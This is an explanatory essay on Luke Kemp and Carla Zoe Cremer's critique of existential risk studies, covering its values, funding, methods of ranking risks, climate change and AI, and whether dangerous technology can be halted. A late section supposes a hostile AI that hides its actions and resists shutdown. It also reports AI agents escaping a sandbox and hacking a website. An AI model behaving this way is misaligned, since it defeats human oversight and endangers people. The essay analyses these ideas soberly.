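# Luke Kemp's critique of existential risk studies and its focus on AI

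## What is the "techno-utopian approach", and whose values does it express?

Luke Kemp, a research affiliate of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge, studies societal collapse and global catastrophe. He is also a critic of the centre's field, existential risk studies, which is the academic study of human extinction and global catastrophe. Kemp argues that the field rests on weak methods and on moral values few people share, and that its leading writers wrongly treat dangerous technology as unstoppable. His book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) traces the collapse of past societies to concentrated power and extends the argument to AI. The dispute has practical consequences because scholars of existential risk advise governments, and what they count as an existential risk affects where money and political attention go.

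Kemp came to the subject from international relations and economics. CSER lists a doctorate from the Australian National University and a former post as senior economist at the consultancy Vivid Economics. He also advised the Australian Parliament on ratifying the Paris Agreement on climate change, according to NDIAS's *Luke Kemp*, a profile from the Notre Dame institute where he held a fellowship in 2023–24. Biographies give his Cambridge title as "research associate" or "research affiliate". An undated one from CSaP, the university's science and policy centre, uses the first, and the Notre Dame profile uses both. "Research affiliate" is the safer description of his present role, since it appears on his publisher's page, Penguin's *Luke Kemp*, and in the Sydney Writers' Festival's *Luke Kemp*, which postdates *Goliath's Curse*.

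Kemp wrote his main critique of the field with Carla Zoe Cremer, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre. *Democratising Risk* appeared as a preprint in December 2021. The 2024 version, a chapter in an open-access book, has the same argument and most of the same wording.

Many of the people they criticise belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good. The philosopher Alice Crary, herself a critic, writes that it began as a modestly funded Oxford enterprise concerned with poverty and factory farming, and grew until its affiliated groups directed over $400 million a year (Crary, 2023). As it grew, two of its leading philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, began using the term "longtermism" for the view that humanity stands at a crossroads between self-destruction and a glorious future.

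### Three beliefs and some very large numbers

"Techno-utopian approach" is Cremer and Kemp's own label for the outlook that, they say, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's early papers used to found the field. It combines three positions. Transhumanism holds that it is valuable to move beyond the present human form, towards much longer lives, greater intelligence and more pleasure, perhaps in modified bodies or in computers. Total utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall, so an extra happy life counts in full no matter who lives it or when. Strong longtermism holds that, at least in some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the far future.

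These three ideas reinforce one another. If posthuman lives are better, and each additional life adds to the total, then the size of the future population matters enormously, and strong longtermism holds that people alive today have a duty to that population. Cremer and Kemp collect the population estimates behind this reasoning. Jason Matheney's low estimate is 10^16 future people if humanity never leaves Earth. Bostrom estimates 10^38 simulated minds per century, assuming our descendants settle Earth's supercluster of galaxies as fast as they can and turn its matter into computers. With wider settlement, the total could reach 10^58.

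Even Matheney's figure means more than a million future people for every person now alive. The case for putting the far future first therefore does not depend on simulated minds, space travel or transhumanism. The further claim that it is a catastrophe for a society to stop developing technology does depend on them, and Bostrom included that claim in the field's most cited definition.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

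In 2002 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". In 2013 he listed four ways this could happen. Humanity could die out before reaching technological maturity, his term for the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. It could survive but never reach maturity, because civilisation collapses permanently or progress levels off. It could reach maturity in an irredeemably flawed way. Or it could reach maturity but come to ruin before using what it had achieved.

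Bostrom's list of existential catastrophes includes both a nuclear war that kills everyone in the next few decades and a future in which people live fairly and sustainably on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. Both qualify because humanity never reaches technological maturity. Cremer and Kemp think many people would balk at treating the two as morally equivalent.

The odd result comes from the size of the maximum used for comparison. If ten billion people are alive at any time and each lives for a century, there will be 10^17 lives over a billion years. Bostrom's figure for one century of simulated minds is 10^21 times larger, so a billion good years count for almost nothing by comparison.

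"Morally equivalent" is a slight overstatement, though. Putting two outcomes in the same category doesn't imply that they are equally bad, and any total utilitarian would prefer 10^17 happy lives to none. The example does show that Bostrom's "existential catastrophe" includes a future that a great many people might gladly accept.

Ord's definition, from his book *The Precipice*, drops technological maturity and defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". A third definition is based on losing a large fraction of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and summed. Neither definition says what is valuable, but Cremer and Kemp doubt that they are neutral between philosophies. They point out that the last chapter of *The Precipice* dwells on transhumanist expansion into space, and that Ord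 counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe without explaining why someone who prizes virtue, freedom or equality should agree. The one advantage they see in Bostrom's version is that readers can spot the transhumanism and reject it.

Ord can defend his position on the loss of agriculture and industry more easily than Cremer and Kemp allow. When Cremer announced the preprint on effective altruism's main discussion forum, in Cremer (2021), *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, one commenter replied that a long future in which 48.6% of infants and children die is abhorrent, which people can believe without being transhumanists.

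The vagueness of the definitions is harder to defend. They don't specify how much potential humanity must lose, or how sure anyone must be that the loss is permanent, so two analysts can follow the same definition and disagree about which risks qualify. Journalists get confused too. Cremer and Kemp complain that the media keep reporting Ord's one-in-six estimate for an existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction.

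Ord wants humanity first to reduce existential risk to a minimum, a condition he calls existential security, and then to hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what humanity's potential is. Cremer and Kemp think this order is backwards, because we cannot identify threats to our potential, or tell that we have secured it, until we have some idea what it is.

They consider the reply, on Ord's behalf, that the aim is simply to keep good options open. This reply works for an asteroid strike, which would wipe out almost every future anybody wants. It fails for dystopias, because calling a society dystopian requires a moral judgement. It also fails for technology policy, where a transhumanist sees slowing down as a danger and someone else sees it as a precaution. The objection holds for dystopia and stagnation, but it does not weaken the case for preventing extinction.

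Cremer and Kemp propose splitting the subject into four separate parts. Extinction ethics would cover how bad the end of humanity would be and why. "Existential ethics" would cover which kinds of society are good, now and in the far future. The other two parts would be scientific, one on what makes global catastrophes likely and one on what makes extinction likely. A researcher could then estimate the chance that a pandemic kills everyone without first deciding whether a technological plateau is a tragedy.

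That division is sensible for estimating probabilities. It helps less with decisions, because nobody can say how much to spend or how much liberty to give up without returning to the ethics. Cremer and Kemp accept that the two will overlap there. A sympathetic commenter under Cremer's post agreed that "extinction risk" is the more precise term, but suspected that researchers' estimates differ mostly because they expect different futures, and only a little because of definitions.

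### How rare is the outlook?

Cremer and Kemp call the techno-utopian vision "likely a rare view among the global population", but their direct evidence is thin. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judges actions by their results, and total utilitarians can only be a fraction of those. But professional philosophers don't represent the general population. Cremer and Kemp also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, of whom 90% were men, with a median age in the early thirties. That survey is nearly two decades old and covers only members, so it doesn't measure how many other people would accept the association's ideas. Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many would.

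The studies that did put such questions to lay people gave mixed results. Caviola and colleagues found support for adding future people in some contexts. Schubert and colleagues found some overlap between lay intuitions and the arguments of existential risk scholars, though it depended heavily on how they framed the question. That leaves the informal inference that three uncommon beliefs must be rarer still in combination, which is probably true but isn't based on a measurement.

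Cremer and Kemp themselves say that the outlook's rarity doesn't make it false. They worry about relying on one unusual view for decisions that affect everybody. One forum critic answered that majorities have a terrible record, and that Bentham and Mill were right to press unpopular views about women and animals. A defender of the paper replied that Bentham was arguing against his own privileges, whereas this outlook suits the people who fund it. The critic then asked how spending on pandemics and nuclear war entrenches anyone's power, and got only a partial answer, that the money goes mostly to wealthy Western organisations rather than to the global poor.

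Some people in the field replied instead that they did not recognise themselves in the description. One researcher, who had moved from public health to extinction risk and worked on it for five or six years, welcomed the paper but was surprised by its claim that techno-utopianism was the dominant paradigm. This researcher had never been attracted to strong longtermism or transhumanism and saw extinction as the limiting case of ordinary risk. Another commenter thought most modern work on longtermism did not rely on the assumptions Cremer and Kemp describe.

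Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an "ideal type", a simplified model that real cases match to varying degrees. They compare it to capitalism, a term we use although capitalist countries differ. That is fair, and it means a few dissenters can't refute their account, but they still need to show how closely the field fits the model. As evidence, they offer citation counts and the content of the field's best-known books. Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers together had 1,046 citations by May 2021, against 24 for a 2018 paper with an alternative framework. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and the older papers had more time to collect citations. Citations show whose definitions scholars use, but they are a poor guide to what those scholars believe about simulated minds.

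People can also worry about extinction for the sake of those who already exist. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) explains why he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety. He calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. This counts only the more than eight billion people now alive, not future generations. Cremer and Kemp would not object to this step. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who holds that extinction is wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, and they accept that many moral theories give reasons to prevent it.

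The present-lives argument cannot justify the extreme priority that strong longtermism gives to extinction over other disasters. If only living people count, extinction would kill ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. If Matheny's 10^16 future people also count, and humanity would recover from the smaller disaster, extinction becomes more than ten million times worse.

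One commenter described an intermediate position, imagining someone who has no interest in transhumanism, wants eight billion ordinary humans to go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and gives future people 1% of the weight of present ones. With 80-year lives, those future people would still count for about twelve times as much as the present population. The commenter argued that this person would make many of the same practical choices as a techno-utopian, but granted that the case for existential risk research looks many orders of magnitude weaker to anyone who sets the far future aside. The outlook therefore matters less to whether extinction deserves attention than to how much priority it should have over everything else.

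Cremer and Kemp don't reject every part of the techno-utopian approach. "We are both longtermists", Cremer wrote in reply to reviewers, adding that they were probably not the techno-utopian kind.

### Money and dissent

Cremer and Kemp believe the outlook is uncommon, and they explain its success partly by money. A footnote to the preprint lists some of the donors. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million and sat on CSER's advisory board. Jaan Tallinn, a technology millionaire, co-founded CSER. The largest sums came from Open Philanthropy, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. By 1 December 2021 it had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, not all of them existential, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and over $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. More than $14 million had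 gone to the Future of Humanity Institute, where Cremer worked. These figures are good evidence that the field relied on a few rich people, but not that any donor ever dictated a conclusion.

According to Cremer's post, more than 20 people reviewed the paper, and some of them, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication because they thought criticism of central figures could cost them effective altruist funding. She said some reviewers also accused her and Kemp of bad intentions. She did not name the reviewers, to protect their privacy, and wrote of the fears about funding, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted."

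Funders replied in the same thread. MacAskill apologised for what the authors had gone through and offered to fund critical work on longtermism. A grantmaker whom others call Nick wrote that such criticism would not count against the authors or their institutions in any of his decisions. Somebody from Open Philanthropy agreed and added that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which also makes grants, said that it too wanted to fund critiques.

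Another commenter, about to start a job at Open Philanthropy, had searched its grants database and found no grants to CSER, Kemp's centre, so there was no funding to withdraw. Cremer's institute did depend on the foundation, but the commenter found it inconceivable that it would lose a grant over one paper. Cremer largely agreed. She had seen no evidence that justified the senior scholars' fears, and her own dealings with the foundation suggested the opposite. She was concerned that people with influence over junior researchers' jobs had acted on those fears anyway.

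That charge is more modest and more believable than donor censorship, but it still rests on the authors' word, since nobody has produced a document or a named witness. No funder is known to have punished anyone over the paper. Some of the hostility may also have been ordinary criticism. A popular comment, for example, faulted the paper for covering too much and for asserting claims it should have argued for.

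Émile Torres, a fierce public opponent of longtermism, later disclosed having been a co-author of the paper, and a commenter called the omission deceptive. Cremer replied that Torres and Kemp had written a very early draft, that the collaboration ended over tone and content, and that the people who pressed her not to publish knew nothing about it.

Cremer took the story to a general audience in January 2023 with a Vox article, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (Cremer, 2023). Two months earlier, FTX had collapsed. It was the cryptocurrency exchange of Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Cremer reported a dozen private messages from effective altruists who thanked her for speaking up or admitted they had been afraid to. She also described a meeting with MacAskill in February 2022, at which she proposed conflict-of-interest reporting, whistleblower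 incentives and democratic control of grants. By her account, the movement adopted none of these proposals. She blamed the FTX affair on institutions that let a few people take large risks on behalf of everyone else, rather than on longtermism or utilitarianism. Her argument would therefore hold even if all three pillars of the techno-utopian approach were sound.

MacAskill seems to have come to agree with Cremer in part. She wrote on the forum, as CarlaZoeC, that he had tweeted after FTX failed that he believed he had been wrong to give such measures low priority. In the same month as her article, other forum members published a longer list of possible reforms, some of them openly borrowed from hers. They called the list preliminary and expected some of the ideas to fail. The list is evidence that her proposals had supporters, but not that any large funder had given up control of its grants.

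## Why does Kemp object to treating AI as the leading existential risk?

Cremer and Kemp also object to the field's methods, and this objection would apply even if everyone shared the field's values. They think existential risk scholars have no reliable way to rank dangers, and that AI comes first largely because of how those scholars rank them.

Ord's ranking of existential risks in *The Precipice* is the best known. He puts the total chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six. The largest part comes from AI that isn't aligned with human aims, at about one in ten, while he puts climate change at about one in a thousand. Cremer and Kemp point out that Ord's estimate for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers, which they consider a doubtful guide to whether AI is an existential risk. Other scholars have given higher totals. Bostrom put the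 figure above one in four, and the astronomer Martin Rees says one in two by 2100, though he counts collapse as well as extinction.

### How a danger comes to count as "direct"

Ord distinguishes direct risks, which could destroy humanity's prospects on their own, from "risk factors", which only make such an outcome more likely. He thinks risk factors deserve some spending but puts direct risks first. Bostrom was harsher in 2002, when he described the great disasters of the past as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life".

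Cremer and Kemp think that ranking dangers by how directly they could kill everyone is misleading, because stories in which a danger kills everyone in a few steps are easiest to tell when few facts can contradict them. They warn that a field searching for "the one hazard to kill them all" will produce science fiction. In 2021, nobody had built the kind of AI system described in such stories, so nobody could rule them out. Climate scientists have measurements, models and a geological record, and when other writers add up the damage they predict, the total falls short of killing everyone. This pushes AI up the ranking and climate change down, although far more data support the dangers of climate change.

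Ord concedes part of this, calling AI "the most speculative case for a major risk in this book". Cremer and Kemp add that AI isn't really one hazard, since each route from AI to extinction needs its own assumptions about what the system is and how people use it. They also doubt that anyone can tell in advance which global disasters humanity would recover from, given that economists struggle to forecast GDP a year ahead.

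Kemp is right that a story nobody can check is poor evidence, but that doesn't mean AI should rank lower among existential risks. When evidence is thin, an estimate of the risk could be too high or too low. Good data can rule out the worst outcomes as well as confirm moderate ones, but nobody has data that good for AI.

Kemp himself treats uncertainty as a reason for concern when the subject is the climate. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) write of poorly understood cloud feedbacks that "large uncertainties about dangerous surprises are reasons to prioritize rather than neglect them". If ignorance is a reason to take clouds more seriously, Kemp needs to explain why it is a reason to take AI less seriously. The best explanation open to him is that the unknowns in climate science concern a physical system that people have long measured, whereas the AI scenarios of 2021 concerned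 a machine that didn't exist. That contrast was strong when he and Cremer wrote, but it has weakened since.

### Risk in four parts

Cremer and Kemp want the field to borrow a model from disaster research and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. The model divides a risk into four parts. The hazard is the harmful event. Exposure means the people and things in its way, and vulnerability means how easily they come to harm. Response covers the effects, including harmful ones, of what people do about the danger. Analysts then look for cascades, in which one failure sets off another. For example, a cyclone that destroys the electricity grid leaves people defenceless against the heatwave that follows.

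Most of the field's books do little more than list hazards. Ord, for example, considers supervolcanoes, but Cremer and Kemp note that a much smaller eruption could be catastrophic if it damaged critical infrastructure.

Their most instructive example is stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by releasing reflective particles high in the atmosphere. The particles don't appear to threaten a global catastrophe directly, so a list of hazards would leave them out. But suppose governments use them for decades while greenhouse gases keep building up, and the particles hide the warming those gases would cause. Then a nuclear war, a solar flare or a volcanic eruption disables the system for a long time. The existing particles fall out of the air and the hidden warming arrives quickly, which researchers call termination shock. It hits societies that the first disaster has already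 damaged.

In the model's terms, the spraying is a response to one danger that makes the world more vulnerable to others. Kemp and a co-author studied this case in 2021 and concluded that aerosol injection might improve the typical outcome but make the worst outcomes worse than the warming it was meant to offset.

The model is good at finding combinations that a list would miss, but it doesn't rank risks. Cremer and Kemp say researchers should ask how much a given process raises the overall likelihood of extinction. Dividing a risk into four parts doesn't measure that increase.

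### Climate change as the test case

Kemp and ten co-authors apply this method in *Climate Endgame*, which proposes a research programme with four strands: how extreme the climate could become in the long run, how it could cause mass death and illness, how fragile societies are, and how to combine the findings into an "integrated catastrophe assessment". They expect the main causes of death to be famine and undernutrition, extreme weather, conflict, and diseases carried by insects and other vectors.

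The best-known projection by Kemp and colleagues is that by 2070, in a scenario with fairly high emissions and population growth, about two billion people would live in places where the average annual temperature exceeds 29°C. About 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf Coast. Many of the places that would be this hot are in states that are already fragile, and Kemp and colleagues map them alongside the capitals of nuclear powers and the laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens. They also worry about food, because the top four maize-growing regions produce 87% of the world's crop, and the yearly chance of production losses above 10% there rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C.

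John Halstead had argued, from a longtermist standpoint, that climate change is unlikely to be an existential risk. Cremer and Kemp complain that Halstead never defined "existential risk", and they reject the approach of adding up predicted effects and asking whether the total would kill everyone.

Still, the heat figures show why Halstead's conclusion is hard to refute. Two billion people living in such conditions would be an unprecedented disaster, but most of humanity would live elsewhere, and some people already cope with those temperatures. Extinction would require a further step, such as a war, an engineered disease or a second catastrophe from which a weakened world couldn't recover. Kemp and colleagues describe these steps but don't estimate how likely they are. The map, which they call a rough proxy, shows that heat, weak states and dangerous weapons may occur in the same regions,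 but not that heat leads to the use of those weapons.

Kemp and colleagues also change the question by defining an "extinction threat" as a plausible and significant contributor to total extinction risk. Climate change could meet that standard and still be very unlikely to cause human extinction by itself, so Kemp and Halstead can both be right. Whether it meets the standard depends on what "significant" means, and Kemp and colleagues admit that the word is ambiguous. Cremer and Kemp had criticised Ord's definition for similar vagueness.

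Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie made the main published criticism in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They agreed that researchers should study such outcomes but denied that researchers neglect them. About half of the scenario mentions in the IPCC's recent reports on climate impacts were of the highest emissions scenarios, which experts now widely consider implausible. The scenario behind the figure of two billion assumes a world that still relies heavily on coal in 2100 and has no climate policy. On a more plausible high path, warming would reach 2.1–3.5°C by 2100 and cost roughly 2% to 15% of world GDP. Burgess and colleagues also warned that fear can itself cause harm. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. Such harm is a response risk, the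 category that Cremer and Kemp accuse other scholars of ignoring.

Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Reply to Burgess et al*, conceded that emissions on that scale look unlikely, but argued that temperatures could still rise as much if the Earth reacts more strongly than expected or if emissions continue for longer. That is a fair point about the coming centuries, and the IPCC gives an 18% chance that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by more than 4.5°C. The argument gives less support to the figure of two billion by 2070, which is better read as the result of a pessimistic scenario than as a forecast. They answered the objection about fear by saying that research on nuclear winter had encouraged disarmament, not dictatorship.

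In their reply, they also calculate how small risks combine. Catastrophe could arise in any of five layers: emissions, the Earth's reaction, the impacts, the fragility of societies and the human response. If each layer has a 99% chance of turning out safely, and the layers are independent, the chance that all five do is 0.99^5, or about 95%, which leaves about a 5% chance of catastrophe.

The multiplication is right, but the 1% is an assumption. Kemp and colleagues add that the layers aren't really independent, suggesting that this makes the risk higher. But if each layer has a 1% chance of failing, the chance that at least one of the five fails can't exceed 5%, and it falls towards 1% if the layers tend to fail together. Cascades can increase the risk much only if they raise the 1% itself, and nobody has measured by how much they do. Cremer and Kemp distrust Ord's estimate of one in six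 because readers may mistake a personal judgement for a scientific result, and readers could make the same mistake about this 5%.

In *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) supported the research but feared it could make climate change look unsolvable and discourage people from acting.

### Bostrom's sum and Pascal's mugger

Cremer and Kemp also object to how the field uses expected value to set priorities. Expected value works well when people know the odds, as in insurance. In existential risk, the probabilities are usually small and very uncertain, while the number of future people is enormous.

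They quote an example from Bostrom's 2013 paper. Suppose there is only a 1% chance that 10^54 people will come to exist. Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" is then worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. The stated inputs give a different answer:

- A 1% chance of 10^54 people is 10^52 expected lives.
- A billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20.
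- Multiplying the two gives 10^32 expected lives.
- Dividing by a billion lives gives a multiple of 10^23.

Bostrom's multiple of a hundred billion, or 10^11, is too small by a factor of a trillion. If the 10^54 stands for years of life rather than people, and a life lasts a century, the correct multiple is still 10^21. The error understates his case, but even a trillionfold correction doesn't change what he recommends. That is a good reason to be wary of the method, since its recommendations hardly depend on its inputs.

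Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging. A stranger claims to be a wizard and offers Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. Pascal doesn't believe him. But if he allows even one chance in a quadrillion that the stranger is honest, the offer is worth a thousand happy days on average, and he should hand over the wallet. A related problem, called fanaticism, is that a terrible enough outcome can demand great effort however improbable it is. Cremer and Kemp acknowledge that fanaticism has serious defenders and that theorists may yet solve these puzzles. Until then, they suggest giving no significant share of money or attention to dangers that fall below a threshold of plausibility.

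Scholars in the field told Cremer and Kemp that none of this affects AI risk, because its probability isn't tiny. Cremer and Kemp answer that this avoids the general problem and assumes that the estimates are trustworthy. But the scholars' reply is a good defence of work on AI. In late 2023, nearly 3,000 AI experts gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction from AI, according to Semafor's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. If the true figure is a tenth of that, the expected death toll would still be 40 million, counting only the eight billion people now alive. A project that lowered the risk by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. Gowers used the same kind of ordinary calculation.

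The 5% figure itself doesn't deserve much trust. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that leading researchers put the odds of an AI catastrophe at 10%, 20% and sometimes far more. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. When well-informed people's estimates differ by a factor of ten, they aren't derived from shared evidence, and Cremer and Kemp made the same criticism of Ord. Their objection weakens any precise ranking of AI risk, but it doesn't show that the risk is as low as the wizard's.

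### A hazard that can fight back

Another reason to treat AI differently from a volcano or a drought is that a capable AI system with harmful goals could search for weaknesses, hide what it was doing and work against attempts to stop it. Survivors of a climate disaster could at least start to rebuild, but a hostile AI system might prevent that. The idea of a direct risk therefore has some basis.

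The argument that AI will cause human extinction depends on someone building superhuman AI. According to Lawfare, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who make this argument, expect that to happen because some company executives openly plan to build superintelligence and stand to profit from it, AI could automate AI research, and no law of physics prevents silicon minds from surpassing biological ones. These reasons make superhuman AI more likely, but they don't show that it would want to kill everyone or how it would do so.

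Cremer and Kemp's model can account for an adversary. A hostile program needs access to computers, money, weapons or laboratories before it can do physical harm, so exposure and vulnerability matter at least as much as they do for a passive hazard. Analysts would go wrong with the model only if they assumed that the hazard stayed the same while people strengthened their defences.

The evidence has changed most on loss of control. In July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and hacked the website of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Fortune, 2026). When Cremer and Kemp wrote, only arguments supported scenarios in which AI systems break out of their permitted limits. Now there is a real case, and such scenarios pass the plausibility test they proposed.

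The break-in provides much less evidence about extinction. The chance that humanity dies out through a loss of control equals the chance that people lose control, multiplied by the chance that everyone then dies. The break-in provides only partial evidence about the first chance, because the agents escaped one test environment but did not permanently escape human control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report describes today's systems as incapable of making humanity lose control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The break-in is evidence of progress on at least one of these, gaining access to real-world systems, but it provides no evidence about whether everyone would die after a loss of control.

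Scholarship on that later step is still weak. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk and found bold claims, often unsupported, and little attention to infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. This closely matches the 2021 complaint. But Bareis and colleagues searched the databases in September 2024, well before the break-in, and left out the blogs, books and commentaries where, as they note, much of the debate takes place. Their review covers only the academic literature up to that date and can't show that the danger is small.

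In *Goliath's Curse*, Kemp (2025) doesn't dismiss the danger of AI. He places it among "new, more hypothetical technological terrors", beside the better-studied threats of nuclear war and climate change. He finds it strange that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 warning about extinction from the technology they were building. He notes that a Czech play of the 1920s already had intelligent machines wiping out their makers, but adds that old fears of this kind don't invalidate present ones. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, treating the extinction story as something the AI industry has imposed on everyone else.

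Kemp still objects to studying global risks as a checklist. He calls work on controllable AI useful but short-termist, because it leaves the causes of arms races in place. The show notes for El Podcast's *From Rome to Right Now*, an interview about the book, quote Kemp as calling AI "an accelerant" of arms races and surveillance. They add that AI needn't resemble Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, to be dangerous. On this view, AI does much of its damage by making other threats worse, which is what Ord means by a risk factor. This doesn't settle where AI ranks, because by worsening the threats from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and war all at once, it could add more to the total risk of extinction than any of them does alone.

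## Can dangerous technology such as advanced AI be stopped, and who should decide?

Scholars of existential risk mostly agree that natural hazards contribute little to it. Ord's best guess is that all natural hazards together pose at most a 0.05% chance of existential catastrophe per century, out of a total risk of one in six, with human activity accounting for the rest. Cremer and Kemp therefore found it odd that the field so seldom asked how to stop dangerous inventions. Ord accepts that slowing or halting AI could reduce the danger, but he recommends research on aligned AI over a delay or a ban. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, repeated his advice in a report for British policymakers.

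Cremer and Kemp think the field is prone to technological determinism, the belief that technology advances along a path that politics cannot stop or redirect. They suspect this belief is partly wishful. Researchers in the field who study biological risks are often willing to halt experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and Cremer and Kemp have seen no convincing argument that biology is easier to stop than computing. They suggest the difference may be that the techno-utopian future requires AI but not deadlier viruses.

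### How inevitable is technology?

The best-known statement of the idea is the Technological Completion Conjecture. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) wrote that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological development doesn't effectively cease. On this view, funders can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but a neglected one will arrive later, either by an indirect route or because general progress has made it easy.

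The conjecture is weaker than it sounds. Bostrom says that people can find it plausible without accepting a strong form of determinism, and that obtaining a capability doesn't mean using it. The conjecture also sets no dates, so it is compatible with a fifty-year ban on superhuman AI. It does count against a permanent ban. Bostrom has a separate reason to reject that, because a permanent halt to technology would be an existential catastrophe by his definition.

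The argument from competition is a more serious obstacle to a temporary ban. A country or company that holds back risks losing to one that doesn't, so somebody will build anything that confers a large military or economic advantage. Cremer and Kemp reply with cases in which people didn't adopt the most useful technology. Early mill owners, for example, switched from water power to steam while water was still more dependable and efficient, because they could put steam engines in towns full of poor people who needed work. This shows that efficiency alone doesn't decide which machine spreads, but it is weak evidence against the argument from competition, because the mill owners were seeking profit.

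### The treaty on weather warfare

Cremer and Kemp's main evidence that governments can restrain a technology is the Environmental Modification Convention (ENMOD). From 1967 to 1972, the US Air Force secretly seeded clouds over Vietnam and Laos to lengthen the monsoon and flood enemy supply roads. According to Chatham House's *Geoengineering* (2022), ethical concern about this programme, Operation Popeye, led to the treaty. The UN General Assembly approved ENMOD in 1976, and Cremer and Kemp say it seems to have curtailed further research.

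American records suggest the superpowers gave up very little. In *Possible International Restraints on Environmental Warfare*, a 1974 paper for the US National Security Council, Michael Guhin called the results of the Vietnam rainmaking "limited and unquantifiable". A weather weapon would work only when the right clouds coincided with a tactical opportunity. Guhin thought most of the drastic techniques under discussion, such as changing the climate or setting off earthquakes, would have little or no military use even if somebody developed them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff preferred no treaty but said a ban on those techniques would not seriously harm the US military position. In a covering memo to Henry Kissinger, Guhin warned that critics might accuse the United States of offering to ban everything except what it already knew how to do.

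Some officials rated weather weapons more highly. A Department of Defense paper described changes to rainfall, fog and cyclones as operations of major military significance. But steering a cyclone was still only theoretical, and ENMOD left room for smaller operations because it forbids hostile use only where the effects are "widespread, long-lasting or severe", according to UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use*. Guhin's paper did not even discuss limits on military research. Civilian rainmaking has continued, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were expanding it in 2022. ENMOD is therefore a poor guide to AI, which companies and governments want badly and already use.

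Nuclear weapons are a better example because they are clearly useful. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. He warns against assuming that any abandoned technology must have been unworkable, and finds cases where treaty commitments, public pressure or fear of the risks were decisive. These cases refute the strong form of determinism, but Maas doesn't expect restraint on AI to be easy. Several abandoned projects had a single institutional owner and no prospect of profit along the way, whereas AI has many developers and earns money at every stage.

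Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, reviews a longer list of bans, on everything from margarine to human cloning. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one body can decide on a ban and enforce it. Human cloning was easy to ban because hardly anyone wanted it. Advanced AI needs such facilities for now, because developers train it in large data centres full of specialised chips. But many people want it, and no single body can decide for both the United States and China.

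Sandberg adds that none of the bans was completely effective. How much that matters depends on the danger. An imperfect ban on nuclear weapons still leaves the world with fewer of them. If one uncontrolled superhuman system could kill everyone, an imperfect ban on AI would only delay the danger, though the delay could be valuable if people used it to make AI safe.

### Building the safe things first

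Bostrom's alternative to a ban is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Cryptographers are already doing this with quantum-resistant encryption, which they want in place before anyone builds a quantum computer that can break today's codes. The equivalent for AI is to advance alignment research faster than capabilities.

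Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell years ahead which inventions will be dangerous. They also see no reason why fine-tuning the speed of many connected technologies across the world should be easier than banning a few. The first doubt has some historical support. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that don't reflect radar. Sandberg recounts that military censors let him publish the work because they saw so little value in it. American engineers then used it to design stealth bombers. Sandberg answers that foresight is easier when the danger lies in a technology's defining feature. Long before physicists built a nuclear bomb, they could tell it would be more destructive than any chemical one. Superhuman AI is arguably a similar case, but individual research projects are harder to sort as safe or dangerous, since a technique that makes a model follow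 instructions also makes it more useful, which speeds up the industry.

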